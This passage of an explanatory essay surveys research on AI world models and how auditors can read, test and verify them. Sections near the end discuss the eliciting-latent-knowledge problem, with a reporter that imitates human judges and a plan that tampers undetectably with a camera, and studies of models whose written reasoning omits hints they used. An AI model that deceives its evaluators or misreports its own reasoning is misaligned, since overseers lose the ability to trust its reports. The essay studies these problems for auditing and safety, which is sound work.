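Both φ and g have to be simple. Otherwise, anyone could perform an arbitrary calculation on the activations and call the result a model of something. Researchers usually require the probe, g, to be linear. For φ, which starts from the real world, they can ask for something that a person could describe or label.

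One of their examples is a network from 2017 that learned to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A single activation tracked whether the reviewer was pleased. Here the world includes the reviewers and their emotions, the model is the reviewer's sentiment, φ is a person labelling the review, and g just reads off that activation.

### Learned, emergent and causal

A world model is learned only if no equally simple probe could read it from the input. By this standard, IRIS learned to represent the ball but not the paddle in Zhang's tests on Breakout, because a linear probe could already read the paddle from the raw pixels.

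This condition is hard to meet for text because word statistics alone contain some geography. Researchers can count how often each pair of words occurs close together in a large collection of documents. A linear calculation on the resulting table roughly recovers geography and relationships such as which city is a country's capital. Gurnee and Tegmark found in 2023 that language models represent places and dates linearly, but this did not yet show that the models had learned a map. A language model doesn't receive a table of word counts, so building its geography may still have taken some computation. But a probe has to do better than the linear calculation on the table before anyone can credit the model with more than word statistics.

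Measurements over time can be just as misleading. A swinging pendulum's state consists of its angle and its speed. A single photograph shows only the angle, but two taken in quick succession also reveal the speed. Floris Takens proved more generally that if a system's state consists of n numbers, 2n + 1 successive readings of one quantity are usually enough to reconstruct it. A network that receives several video frames may therefore only have to pass on speed information that is already in its input.

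Li, Viégas and Wattenberg call a world model emergent if there is also no simple way to read it from the network's output. If engineers train the robot to announce whether the door is locked, we would expect the layer before the announcement to represent the lock, so that representation would not count as emergent.

These two conditions matter more to scientists than to auditors. An insurer checking the lock's status would be satisfied with an activation that merely copied a sensor. A concept bottleneck labeled "back door locked" isn't emergent, because engineers trained it to track the lock, but it may be the easiest part of the robot to inspect.

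An auditor needs the model to be causal, meaning that the second half of the network uses it. Researchers tested this in the Amazon network by fixing the value of the sentiment number. The network wrote negative reviews when the number was set to zero and positive ones when it was set to one. The number determined the tone of the text, but not every character. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg doubt that anyone will find a model inside ChatGPT that completely determines its output.

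A world model can also be local, meaning it works only in some situations. For example, T5's representation of beakers may explain nothing about how T5 handles text on other subjects. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg suspect that local models are the most anyone can hope to find in a general-purpose system. If so, an auditor who has tested a probe only in ordinary situations can't assume that it works in unusual ones, such as a fire.

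A network that engineers call a "world model" may not contain a model of the world by these criteria. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg make this point about Ha and Schmidhuber's design. The name describes the network's job of predicting observations, which a network could do without activations that match any simple picture of the world.

### Predictions on a clock face

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition covers only the current state of the world. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026), in *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, add a test of how a model handles change. They call a latent world model faithful if predicting in latent space gives the same result as letting the world change and then encoding it:

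F̂(r(s), a) = r(F(s, a))

Here s is the state of the world, a is an action, F is what the world really does, r turns a state into its latent representation, and F̂ is the model's prediction. Different states must also have different representations, so that the representation keeps all the information in the state.

Suppose a clock has only an hour hand, which always points exactly at one of the twelve hours, and each action moves the hand forward by a whole number of hours. A model represents each hour by the hand's angle from the top, at 30 degrees per hour. It predicts the effect of an action by adding 30 degrees for each hour moved and starting again from zero at 360. At eleven o'clock the angle is 330 degrees, so for a move of two hours the model predicts 30 degrees (330 + 60 − 360). The real hand moves to one o'clock, which the model also represents as 30 degrees. The predicted angle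 matches the angle for the real hand's new position for every hour and every move, and each hour has its own angle, so the model is faithful.

Now suppose the model represents only the height of the hand's tip above the centre of the clock, on a scale where twelve o'clock is 1. The height is 0.5 at both two o'clock and ten o'clock. An hour later, it is 0 if the hand started at two and 0.87 if it started at ten. No rule can predict both outcomes from 0.5 alone, so this encoding fails however well the model learns to predict.

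An encoding of a 12-hour clock that recorded only whether the hour was odd or even would predict its own next value perfectly, because odd and even hours alternate. But it would represent six different hours in the same way, so accurate prediction in latent space is not enough to make a representation a model of the world.

Full faithfulness is hard to achieve. MuZero's training lets it discard anything that doesn't affect reward, and no robot can represent the complete state of a house. An auditor could limit the test to the locks, keys and people, but anything left out can cause the same problem as the height of the clock hand. If a lock sticks in cold weather and the robot doesn't represent the temperature, the same representation of the door will be followed by different outcomes on warm and cold days.

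### High scores with poor forecasts

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider use latent rollout consistency to measure how closely a model meets the prediction condition. They give the model the start of a recorded episode and the actions that followed, and it predicts one latent state after another without new observations. After a set number of steps, they compare the predicted latent state with the one the encoder computes from what really happened. The score is an R² in percent, so a perfect model scores 100.

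They tested DreamerV3, LeWorldModel and TD-MPC2, an agent that learns to predict latent states, rewards and values without reconstructing images. LeWorldModel learns without rewards and relies on a separate planner. In CartPole, one of three simple simulated tasks, an agent pushes a cart along a rail to swing a pole upright and keep it balanced. Five numbers describe the whole state. In some versions the agent received these numbers directly, and in others it had to work from images. These are some of the CartPole results:

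| System and input | Consistency after 10 steps | Consistency after 30 steps | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3, true state | 95.2 | 81.9 | 871 |
| TD-MPC2, true state | 97.4 | 83.4 | 878 |
| LeWorldModel, true state | 100.0 | 99.9 | 757 |
| TD-MPC2, one image plus true velocities | 79.5 | 5.0 | 865 |
| LeWorldModel, one image plus true velocities | 99.3 | 94.4 | 195 |

The last two rows show that reward is a poor guide to how accurate a model's forecasts are. With the same kind of input, TD-MPC2 did almost as well as it did with the true state, although its predictions 30 steps ahead were barely better than guessing the average. LeWorldModel predicted far better but failed the task. Swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, which last less than a second, so good short forecasts weren't enough to plan the whole movement. TD-MPC2 also learns which actions tend to lead to high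 reward, and this may make up for its poor forecasts.

Without the true velocities, the systems had to infer motion from images. After ten steps, DreamerV3 scored 63.8. Of the two systems that received three frames at a time, TD-MPC2 scored 29.6 and LeWorldModel scored 96.7, but LeWorldModel earned a reward of only 151.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 because the test episodes consisted of random movements. Half of LeWorldModel's training data was also random movements, while the other two systems learned from their own attempts at the task. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider conclude that none of the systems solved the tasks by faithfully modelling the environment. This conclusion fits the results from images better than the results from the true state, where LeWorldModel was almost perfectly consistent on CartPole and also earned a high reward.

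Images are difficult partly because a single frame doesn't show velocity. Adding the true velocities to a single frame raised TD-MPC2's ten-step score from 27.7 to 79.5, but lowered DreamerV3's from 63.8 to 37.9. The form of the information also mattered. In another test, the researchers passed the five true numbers through reversible nonlinear mixing, which changes their form without losing information. LeWorldModel solved the task with one layer of mixing but failed with two or three.

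Probes can completely miss errors in a world model's predictions that cause a planner to fail. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider used an exact CartPole simulator for planning and added errors to its predictions, but left the representation of the current state intact. Probes still recovered the state perfectly, while the reward fell as the predictions got worse.

### A board inside Othello-GPT

The best-known test of whether a sequence model contains a world model uses the game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8×8 board. Each move must trap at least one opposing disc in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. One move can therefore change discs several squares away.

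In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was just a list of squares, and the model received neither the rules nor a picture of the board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93.29% for an untrained network. To rule out memorisation, they chose one of the four possible opening moves and trained another network without any games that began with it. That network's error rate was 0.02%.

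They then tried to read the board from the activations. Linear probes misclassified at least 20% of the squares. A probe with one hidden layer misclassified only 1.7% at the network's best layer, or roughly one square per board. The same kind of probe misclassified more than 25% on a network with random weights, so the low error on the trained network did not come from the probe alone.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues showed that the network used this representation. They adjusted the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, then checked whether the predicted moves were legal on the altered board. In 1,000 positions that could occur in a real game, the network averaged 0.12 mistakes with the adjustment and 2.68 without it. In another 1,000 positions that legal play could never produce, it averaged 0.06 and 2.59 respectively. The network could therefore apply what it had learned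 to boards that could not have appeared in its training games.

The linear probes had failed because they were trained on the wrong labels. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) reports that Othello-GPT represents each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty" from the point of view of the player whose turn it is. The meaning of "mine" switches between black and white with every move, so no single direction stands for black. Linear probes trained on the "mine", "yours" and "empty" labels worked, and simple vector arithmetic could change the model's representation of the board. As with DIAMOND, an unsuitable probe would have misled an inspector.

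Othello-GPT meets Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's conditions to a good approximation. A linear probe can read the board from its activations, but not from the list of moves or the network's predictions, and changing the board represented in the activations changes the predictions. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven language models on the game and recovered the board layout with up to 99% accuracy using an unsupervised method. This is further evidence that such models represent the board, but it doesn't show that they use this representation to make predictions.

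### Many local rules

Sceptics answer that Othello-GPT may have learned many local rules instead of a coherent model. One such rule might be that a move is legal if the square is empty, the next square along a diagonal holds an opposing disc, and the one after that holds the player's own. A network with enough of these rules would rarely make an illegal move, but it could fail in positions that no rule covers. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 analysis which found that the network's computations amount to "bags of heuristics".

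Local rules and a world model are compatible. The diagonal rule depends on what is on three squares, and Othello-GPT could get this information from a shared representation of the board. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) uses decision trees, which are sequences of simple tests, to describe the network's neurons. It also summarises earlier work in which the network updates its representation of the board and then uses it to predict legal moves. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg accept that Othello-GPT has a world model and also relies on brittle rules. In their view, the world model explains only part of what the network does.

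Vafa, Chang and colleagues found a more specific weakness in several kinds of network trained on Othello. When they trained these networks further on small new tasks, the networks tended to treat two different boards alike if both allowed the same next moves. In a related test, networks that had to reproduce the whole board often got some discs wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. They had recovered "enough of" the board for their original task. Similarly, if a robot's task depends only on whether a door will open when pushed, the robot may represent "locked" and "jammed" in the same way, and an inspector who labels that state "locked" would sometimes be wrong.

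This test changes the network's weights through further training and shows how easily the network can apply what it has learned to something new. The interventions on Othello-GPT instead show what a trained network uses to predict moves. An insurer investigating last night's burglary needs evidence from interventions, while an engineer who plans to give the robot new duties also needs evidence from further training.

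### Spaghetti streets in Manhattan

Making legal moves in a game is weak evidence that a program has a world model. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a variant of Connect Four in which players drop discs into seven columns until all are full. If each column holds 1,000 discs, a program that picks columns at random, using no information about the board, will make a legal move in more than 99% of positions.

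"Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model" proposes two stricter tests. In the compression test, a network should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. In the distinction test, it should allow different continuations after sequences that lead to different states, even if the difference appears only many steps later. Both tests use only the network's outputs, so they don't require access to its activations.

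The researchers applied them to networks trained on routes between taxi pickup and drop-off points in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections. Each route was a start, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" or "east". Nearly every turn the networks predicted was possible, and probes could identify the current intersection more than 90% of the time. But a network trained on shortest routes scored only 0.10 out of 1 for compression. One trained on random walks was almost perfect at distinguishing states, but scored 0.50 for compression. When the researchers reconstructed a street map from that network's routes, it contained streets with impossible orientations and flyovers across other streets.

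The practical consequences appeared when the researchers forced the networks to take detours. The network trained on shortest routes completed 99% of trips with valid directions, but only 69% when they replaced 1% of its turns with random legal ones, and fewer than 10% when they replaced 10%. The network trained on random walks still completed 97% of trips when they replaced half its turns. The results were similar for Othello. The network trained on random games did well on both tests, while one trained on championship games failed them and also failed when the researchers forced it to make unusual moves. Varied training data may therefore matter more to a world model than expert data.

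*World Modeling in Transformers* (2026) later disputed what the strange street map means. It points out that a map reconstructed from outputs can't show whether the network has a bad internal map or uses a good one badly. Its interventions show that the taxi network does use an internal map to navigate, and it argues that the errors could come from the mechanisms that locate the network on the map and guide it from there. Similarly, a driver with an accurate street map can get lost by mistaking one corner for another. A bad map and bad use of a good map both lead to wrong turns, but an engineer would have to repair a different part of the system in each case.

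The training objective also affects the map. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) describes networks that learned from the same random walks but also had to predict their own next latent state, much as Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider's prediction condition requires. The map reconstructed from them was visibly closer to the real one. Learning from sequences therefore does not have to produce incoherent maps like those of 2024.

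### Planets without gravity

A model can predict well without representing the causes of what it predicts. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses, and Newton later explained them by a force that depends on mass and distance. On Andreas's scale, Kepler's account is closer to an orrery and Newton's to a simulator. To test which kind of account a network learns, Vafa, Chang and colleagues trained a network on 10 million simulated sequences of planetary positions. It predicted positions in new solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² above 0.9999.

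They then trained the network further to predict the force on each planet, using a few correct examples, and searched for the formula that best matched its predictions. Under Newton's law, the force is proportional to the product of the two masses divided by the square of the distance between them. The network's predictions instead matched nonsensical formulas, one of which was the cosine of the cosine of a multiple of one mass and did not include distance. The search found a different formula for each of five samples of solar systems. The same procedure recovered Newton's law from a model that received the true masses, positions and velocities, so the procedure did not cause the failure.

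Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, traced part of the failure to how the network received its data. Vafa, Chang and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and treated each interval as a separate word, so at the start of training the network had no information about which intervals were close together in space. Even after training, a linear probe recovered the coordinates with an R² of only about 0.86, and a network can't calculate gravity accurately from imprecise distances.

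Liu, Sanborn and colleagues gave new networks the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise to the training data so that small errors would not build up. What the networks represented depended on how many past positions they could use. With 100 positions, probes recovered the shape of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.998 and the forces with an R² of about 0.9. With only two positions, probes recovered the forces with an R² of about 0.999 and the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. The network with 100 positions predicted distant future positions more accurately because noise affected it less.

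These figures are a reason to be cautious about probes. A network that seems to have been fitting ellipses still gave an R² of 0.9 for force, a score that many experiments would treat as success. The two quantities are related, so a network that represents one also carries much information about the other. The researchers did not intervene on either representation, so they showed what the networks represent but not whether the networks use it. They also did not repeat the test with new force predictions, so we don't know whether the network with two positions would apply Newton's law to a new task.

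Data alone often can't determine which latent variables a network should recover, but *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (Zhang, Chen and Chen, 2025) proves that training on many tasks can favour the true ones under certain assumptions. Whether a network has recovered the true variables matters most to an inspector when something changes that was constant in the training data. An ellipse fitted to a planet's past positions can't show where the planet will go after a collision, even if it has predicted the orbit well so far.

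### Readable, used and accurate

An auditor who asks whether a system has a good model of the world may be asking whether its representation is readable, whether the system uses it, or whether it is accurate. A representation is readable if a simple, tested method can turn activations into statements about the world, and probes with suitable controls can provide evidence of this. The system uses the representation if changing it changes behaviour as expected, which interventions can test. The representation is accurate if its statements and forecasts match what happens, which an auditor can check only by comparing them with the world.

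Suppose a probe shows that the robot represented the back door as locked on the night of the burglary. When the insurer's engineers replay the recording with that representation changed to "unlocked", the robot goes to the door and turns the key. The representation is therefore readable, and the robot uses it. But the lock's log shows that the door was unlocked all night and that a faulty sensor gave the robot a wrong reading. Inspection still worked, even though the belief was false, because the insurer learned why the robot stayed on its charger.

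In other cases the representation is accurate, but the auditor can't read it, or can read it but finds that the robot doesn't use it. Task performance doesn't establish whether a representation is accurate, readable or used. TD-MPC2 balanced the pole with poor forecasts, while LeWorldModel failed the same task with good short-term forecasts.

A claim that a model is accurate should also state the conditions under which it holds. The taxi networks gave good directions on familiar routes but not when a detour led off them. In CartPole, prediction errors grew when the cart and pole moved fast. A robot that has learned about its lock only in summer may predict the lock's behaviour correctly for months and then be wrong on the first frosty night. Its average accuracy over the whole year would hide this failure.

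Stanford Law School's *World Models and the Validity of the Learned Environment* turns this point into a requirement that whoever deploys a system that relies on a learned environment should first establish that the environment is valid for its intended use and know where it stops being reliable. It quotes a Stanford policy brief's description of a faulty world model as "a counterfeit of physical reality that can look flawless while being wrong". The system should also keep a time-stamped record of what it perceived, what state it inferred and what it did. An insurer could then compare the robot's inferred state of the door at midnight with the lock's log for the same minute, instead of relying on how accurate the model was in tests.

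## Whether the inspected model is the one the system acts on

An insurer can read a robot's world model correctly and still be wrong about why the robot left the back door open. The reading explains what the robot did only if the robot acted on that model. The dependence premise of the argument for separate world models is that the system acts on the model being inspected. This premise fails if there is a bypass, a route by which information affects behaviour without passing through the inspected component.

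### Where knowledge can sit outside the world model

Many agents combine a world model with a policy and a value function. In a tidy design, information flows along one line:

sensors → world model → policy proposes actions → world model predicts outcomes → value function rates them → action

Knowledge about the house can build up in other parts of this line, and engineers often add connections that skip some of it:

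| Place outside the world model | What it could hold |
|---|---|
| A direct connection from the sensors to the policy | Whatever the camera shows at that moment |
| The policy's own memory | That the door did not open when the robot last tried it |
| The policy's weights | A habit of skipping the back door on Tuesdays, when the cleaner locks it |
| The value function's weights | That an open door at midnight usually ends badly |
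| The planner's objective | Which differences between predicted outcomes count |

Training an agent entirely inside its world model does not prevent this. DreamerV3's policy learns from the world model during training, as Bengio and Hu's inference machine would. When the agent acts, the policy chooses an action from the current latent state without first simulating future states. If an engineer corrected the world model's forecast for a worn lock, the agent would keep acting on the old forecast until someone retrained the policy.

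A value function can hold knowledge even when the agent has no labelled world model. *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function* (2026) examines such an agent in the survival game Crafter. The researchers changed one thing at a time in a game state and recorded how the agent's value estimate responded. The tools and materials the agent carried had a large effect, apparently because they indicate how far an episode has progressed. The researchers conclude that the value function forms a world model. This conclusion is generous, because the estimate could rise when the agent has a sword just because swords tend to come before rewards. But whether or not this knowledge counts as a world model, an inspector who looked only at a separate world model would miss it.

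### A world model recovered from choices

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, its policy must encode how its environment works. The proof includes a procedure for extracting this information by offering the agent choices between goals.

Suppose the lock on the back door catches on 70% of attempts, and an insurer wants to know whether the robot's policy reflects this. The insurer sets a goal that the robot can meet by betting either that the lock will catch at most r times in ten attempts or that it will catch more than r times. The lock has a 35% chance of catching at most six times and a 62% chance of catching at most seven, so a robot that chooses well will switch from the second bet to the first when r reaches 7. From the switch, the insurer can work out that the robot acts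 as if the lock catches between about 65% and 74% of the time. With 100 attempts, the range narrows to about one percentage point. The insurer needs to see only the robot's choices, not its weights or activations.

Real agents do not always choose well, so the theorem allows for failure. Suppose that, for every goal with up to n stages, the agent's chance of success is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance. The error in a recovered probability is then limited by

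|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

where P is the true probability of a transition and P̂ is the recovered one. For the lock, an agent that achieves only half the best possible success rate on goals with up to 101 stages gives an error of at most 0.09. If it does equally well on goals with up to 10,001 stages, the limit falls to 0.009. An agent that often fails at very long tasks must therefore still encode accurate information.

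The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and rules that never change, and that the agent can observe the state fully and get from any state to any other. A house violates several of these assumptions, since the robot can't see the bolt and locks wear out. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result to partly hidden environments and shows that less general agents already carry enough information.

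Richens and colleagues prove that an agent concerned only with the immediate result of its next action can behave optimally without encoding any transition probabilities. An agent can also do well despite large relative errors in the probabilities it assigns to rare events, such as burglaries for an insurer.

Richens and colleagues tested a simplified procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem did not guarantee an accurate result. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell as the agents learned to achieve longer goals.

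The result shows that the policy encodes a model, but not that the agent uses one to plan. The procedure assumes the agent is competent and estimates how the world works, whereas an insurer investigating a mistake wants to know what the robot falsely believed. The same procedure can recover the agent's own beliefs if we assume instead that the agent acts nearly optimally according to them. That assumption is hard to verify for a robot that has just left a door open by mistake.

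### A world model recovered from values

Some agents learn Q-values, which estimate the total reward that will follow from taking a given action in a given state. Letcher, Fellows and colleagues (2026), in *Inverting the Bellman Equation*, recover a world model from these estimates. Several models can fit the Q-values for one goal (value equivalence), so the researchers use an agent that has learned Q-values for several goals.

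Take the same lock, and score the outcomes locked, unlocked and half locked as in the value-equivalence example: 10, 0 and 5 for keeping burglars out, and 0, 10 and 2 for escaping a fire. Suppose the robot's Q-values for turning the key are 7 and 3. Each Q-value is the average worth of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

7 = 10 × P(locked) + 5 × P(half locked)

3 = 10 × P(unlocked) + 2 × P(half locked)

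The first equation alone allows many answers, such as a 40% chance of locked and a 60% chance of half locked. Since the three probabilities must add up to 1, both equations together allow only one answer, a 70% chance of locked and a 30% chance of unlocked.

Letcher and colleagues call their general method P-learning. It starts with a guess at the transition probabilities, checks how well the guess fits the agent's Q-values, and adjusts it to improve the fit. If outcomes are deterministic and the number of states is finite, one goal is nearly always enough. If outcomes are random, the guarantee can require as many goals as there are states, though fewer are enough when each action has only a few possible outcomes, as with the lock.

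The method worked with far fewer goals than the theory requires. In Reacher, a simulated arm with two joints, Letcher and colleagues trained agents on four goals, each a fingertip position. The Q-values were rough, with a normalised error of 0.57, but the extracted model's error was only 0.00012. The researchers then trained new policies entirely inside the extracted model, and these were close to optimal at goals the original agent had never trained on, such as reaching a particular joint velocity. The Q-values therefore contained knowledge that the original agent could not use for those goals.

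In MountainCar, agents trained on positions and those trained on velocities yielded nearly the same model. The two models were about 42 times closer to each other than to the truth. Letcher and colleagues take this as a sign that agents with different objectives can encode similar models. The shared errors might also come from the extraction method or the type of network both agents used. P-learning needs access to the agent's Q-values, policy and rewards, and Letcher and colleagues have not tested it in very large or partly hidden environments.

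### One model or two

Neither result proves that a robot with a labelled world model also has a hidden one. If the robot achieves its goals by consulting the labelled model, its behaviour may encode only that model. The more multi-step goals the control network can achieve without the labelled model, the more likely it is to contain a second model that nobody has inspected.

An auditor can also use these methods to check the labelled model. Suppose the robot's database gives the lock a 95% chance of catching, but the robot's choices between bets imply 70%. Then the robot is not acting on the database entry. If both figures are 70%, that is weaker evidence that the robot is acting on the entry, because a database and a hidden model can agree when both are right. The comparison works only on a robot that accepts many different goals, not on one that follows a fixed routine.

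### Positions the planner could not use

A system can depend on its world model for every decision without using a particular fact in it. For example, LeWorldModel, like other JEPAs, chooses actions by the distance between the vector it predicts they will lead to and the goal vector. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) describes a reproduction of it in TwoRoom, an environment with two rooms separated by a wall with a door. The agent reached 47 of 50 goals (94%) that were 25 steps away.

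*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (Singh, 2026) investigates why the same model reached only 26% of goals that were 100 steps away. Growing prediction error was an unlikely cause, because the planner looked at most 25 steps ahead, and even at 75 steps the model's error was only 19% of the error from assuming that nothing would move. The model also encoded the agent's position, which a linear probe recovered with an R² of 0.99.

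The fault was in how the planner measured progress. Singh compared the true distance between pairs of positions with the distance between their vectors:

| True distance | Average distance between vectors |
|---|---|
| 0–20 | 15.9 |
| 40–60 | 19.7 |
| 80–100 | 20.6 |
| 150–300 | 19.9 |

Beyond about 80 units, the distance between vectors barely changes, and it falls slightly at the longest distances. Moving away from a distant goal could therefore look like progress. In 26 of the 37 failures, the agent finished farther from the goal than it started.

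Singh then kept the same world model and changed only the planner's measure of progress. The planner reached 88% of the distant goals when it used the distance between positions decoded by a probe, and 98% when it used an estimate of the number of steps between two images, which a small network had learned to make from recordings. The second measure tracked straight-line distance less well, but it was larger when the wall was between two points, which matters because the agent has to go around through the door.

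These results come from one simple environment, with one training run per model and 50 goals per test. On the weights released by LeWorldModel's developers, the two measures raised success from 14% to 70% and 34% respectively, so the better measure differed between the two models. Still, an inspector with a good probe would have found that the system represented its position and wrongly concluded that the planner was using it.

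Min, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Low Prediction Error Misleads Planning*, show that the loss can occur in different places. They tested five kinds of latent world model on four tasks. In each test, they applied the planner's measure to encodings of what really happened instead of the model's predictions. For LeWorldModel on Reacher, this raised the rank correlation between the planner's scores and the true results from 0.46 to 0.98, so the loss there came from the predictions. On a task with a movable block, the scores were uninformative for all five kinds of model even when they were based on the real outcomes.

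Min and colleagues also found that the largest part of a model's prediction error is not always the part that matters for decisions. In 14 of 16 combinations of model and task, most of the error was shared by all the actions considered. In six of those 14, correcting the predicted differences between actions improved the choices more than correcting the shared error did. For example, if a robot's model predicts a door's final position five centimetres too far left for every possible push, the robot may still choose the right push.

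### An accurate simulator left unused

Giving an agent an accurate world model does not ensure that the agent will use it. In *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2026) let nine models that process both text and images try out actions in an exact copy of their environment before acting. Across four interactive tasks, GPT-5 used the copy in 21% of cases, and its success rate was 47% without access and 48% with it. Llama-4-Maverick used the copy in almost every case, and its success rate fell from 35% to 27%. Performance dropped further when the researchers required the agents to simulate first.

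GPT-5 came out in 2025, and current models may use such a tool better. But the experiment shows that an agent can have access to an accurate world model without acting on it. An auditor who inspected the simulator would have learned what was going to happen but not what the agent expected.

A similar gap can exist inside a single language model. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) studies an agent in a grid world described in text. The researchers estimated the agent's beliefs from its activations and its own reports, inferred its preferences from its behaviour, and checked whether its actions fitted both. They found its actions did not always follow from these beliefs.

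### Reporters that answer like people

If nobody can read the world model directly, engineers could train another component to answer questions about it. Eliciting latent knowledge is the problem of making those answers reflect what the system represents. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) explains the problem with the SmartVault, an imaginary security system that guards a diamond. A predictor forecasts what the camera will show after each possible plan, and the system chooses a plan whose forecast looks good to people. The predictor is a separate component and the system acts on its forecasts, so both location and dependence hold.

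A complicated plan might make the camera show a diamond that is no longer there. To forecast that video correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering somehow. The engineers therefore add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as whether the diamond is still on its pedestal. They train the reporter on simple cases that people can label with confidence.

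Two different reporters would fit these labels. A direct translator converts the predictor's internal state into an answer. A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the video. They give the same answers in the simple cases, so the labels can't show which one training has produced. When a plan tampers with the camera undetectably, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is safe. If the labellers sometimes make mistakes, training will favour the simulator, because it reproduces their mistakes.

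A readable database can have the same problem if a network fills it in. Suppose engineers train that network on labels from people watching the camera feed. The entry "back door locked" may come to mean that a person watching would say the door is locked. Reading the entry still shows what the robot acted on if the robot acts only on that entry. But if the robot also uses information that bypasses the database, it may act on better information than the database contains.

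*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) defines an honest answer as the one that is most probable according to the system's own model of the world, whether or not it is true. The paper proves that if the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that performs optimally under that feedback will give the evaluator's answers rather than honest ones. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make them in some later situation, training may still produce a system that imitates the evaluator.

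The second result rules out a guarantee but does not show that training will usually fail. It applies to training methods that treat equally capable systems alike, so it might not apply to a method that used interpretability tools to favour honest ones. Friedl and colleagues also assume that people and the system divide the world into the same variables. If the variables differ, it may be unclear what would count as an honest answer.

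### Asking for facts instead of opinions

Bengio argues that a world model expressed in natural language can avoid the most dangerous form of this problem. Because Scientist AI's training data separates facts from claims, an operator can ask whether a statement is true rather than what a person would say about it. In the talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio describes the system as a classifier that answers "true", "false" or "unknown" and trains only on statements whose truth is certain. With enough data and computing power, it should learn to recognise what follows from the evidence. At worst, it would confirm only what people could have deduced and answer "unknown" to everything else.

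Bengio therefore thinks the system may withhold knowledge but will not lie. For uncertain events, the operator can ask whether the probability of harm is between, say, 0.90 and 0.95, since that statement is either true or false. If the system can't confirm that an action is unlikely to cause harm, the operator should block it.

In the SmartVault, this system should treat the video only as a record of what the camera registered. If the evidence didn't show whether someone had tampered with the camera, it should answer "unknown" where the human simulator would answer "yes". The dispute is over whether training would reliably produce this behaviour. Friedl and colleagues state that their results also apply to Scientist AI. Sorting facts from claims should remove many mistakes from the training data, but their second result holds even without mistakes. A system could learn either "true if it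 follows from the evidence" or "true if people's best methods would confirm it". Both rules fit every verified fact, and they give different answers only where those methods fail.

Bengio's guarantee holds only in the limit of enough data and computing power, and he acknowledges that few statements are certain enough to count as facts. He suggests detecting drift in the meanings of the system's variables by comparing them with the meanings an ordinary language model uses. This would catch a system that had started using "locked" for open doors. It would be less useful where people would be fooled, because an ordinary language model also learned the word from what people write.

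Honest answers also don't show that a system acts on the model being inspected. If Scientist AI only checks a separate robot's plans, its answers don't reveal why the robot chose them, just as the verifier's world model in Guaranteed Safe AI doesn't reveal why the system it checks chose its plans.

### Written reasoning as a readable store

Language models already write out reasoning that people can read. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, including Bengio, 2026) sets out what this text must do to count as a faithful explanation. The conclusion should depend on the written steps, so that changing a step would change it, and the text should include every factor that affected the conclusion. The paper also requires the reasoning to be sound, though a model that reasons badly could faithfully report its bad reasoning.

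Written reasoning often fails these tests. Barez and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers put a suggested answer in the prompt. Models usually adopted it, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the suggestion only about 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Barez and colleagues also note other researchers' warning that such tests can overstate the problem. In another example, Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 by combining a rough estimate with a more precise calculation, but when asked how it had done the sum, it described carrying the one. Barez and colleagues consider it misleading when a model leaves out a suggestion it used. An account that omits a shortcut can still be useful if someone checks it.

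Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, measure dependence inside the network. They run a model with and without written reasoning, then replace the activations at the reasoning text with activations from the run without it. As a control, they do the same at randomly chosen words elsewhere. If the first change lowers the log-probability of the reference answer by D and the control lowers it by C, the score is roughly

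(D − C) / (D + C)

with negative results counted as zero. For example, drops of 0.6 and 0.4 give a score of 0.2. A score near zero means that the activations at the reasoning text matter no more than those elsewhere.

The scores were low when averaged over all layers. On questions that require several steps of general knowledge, Phi-4-mini-reasoning, a small model trained to reason, scored 0.08, while the much larger phi-4 scored below 0.01. The tests used few questions, and the results list identical figures for two unrelated models, so individual scores may be unreliable. A low score also doesn't prove that the model ignored its reasoning, because an earlier layer may already have copied the information to other words.

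On school mathematics problems, scores tended to be higher when the calculation was long. This suggests that a model relies more on written steps when it can't easily do the work without them. Similarly, a robot may have little need for a database entry about a door it is looking at, but may have no other way of knowing who borrowed the spare key last month.

### Closing routes, editing and removing

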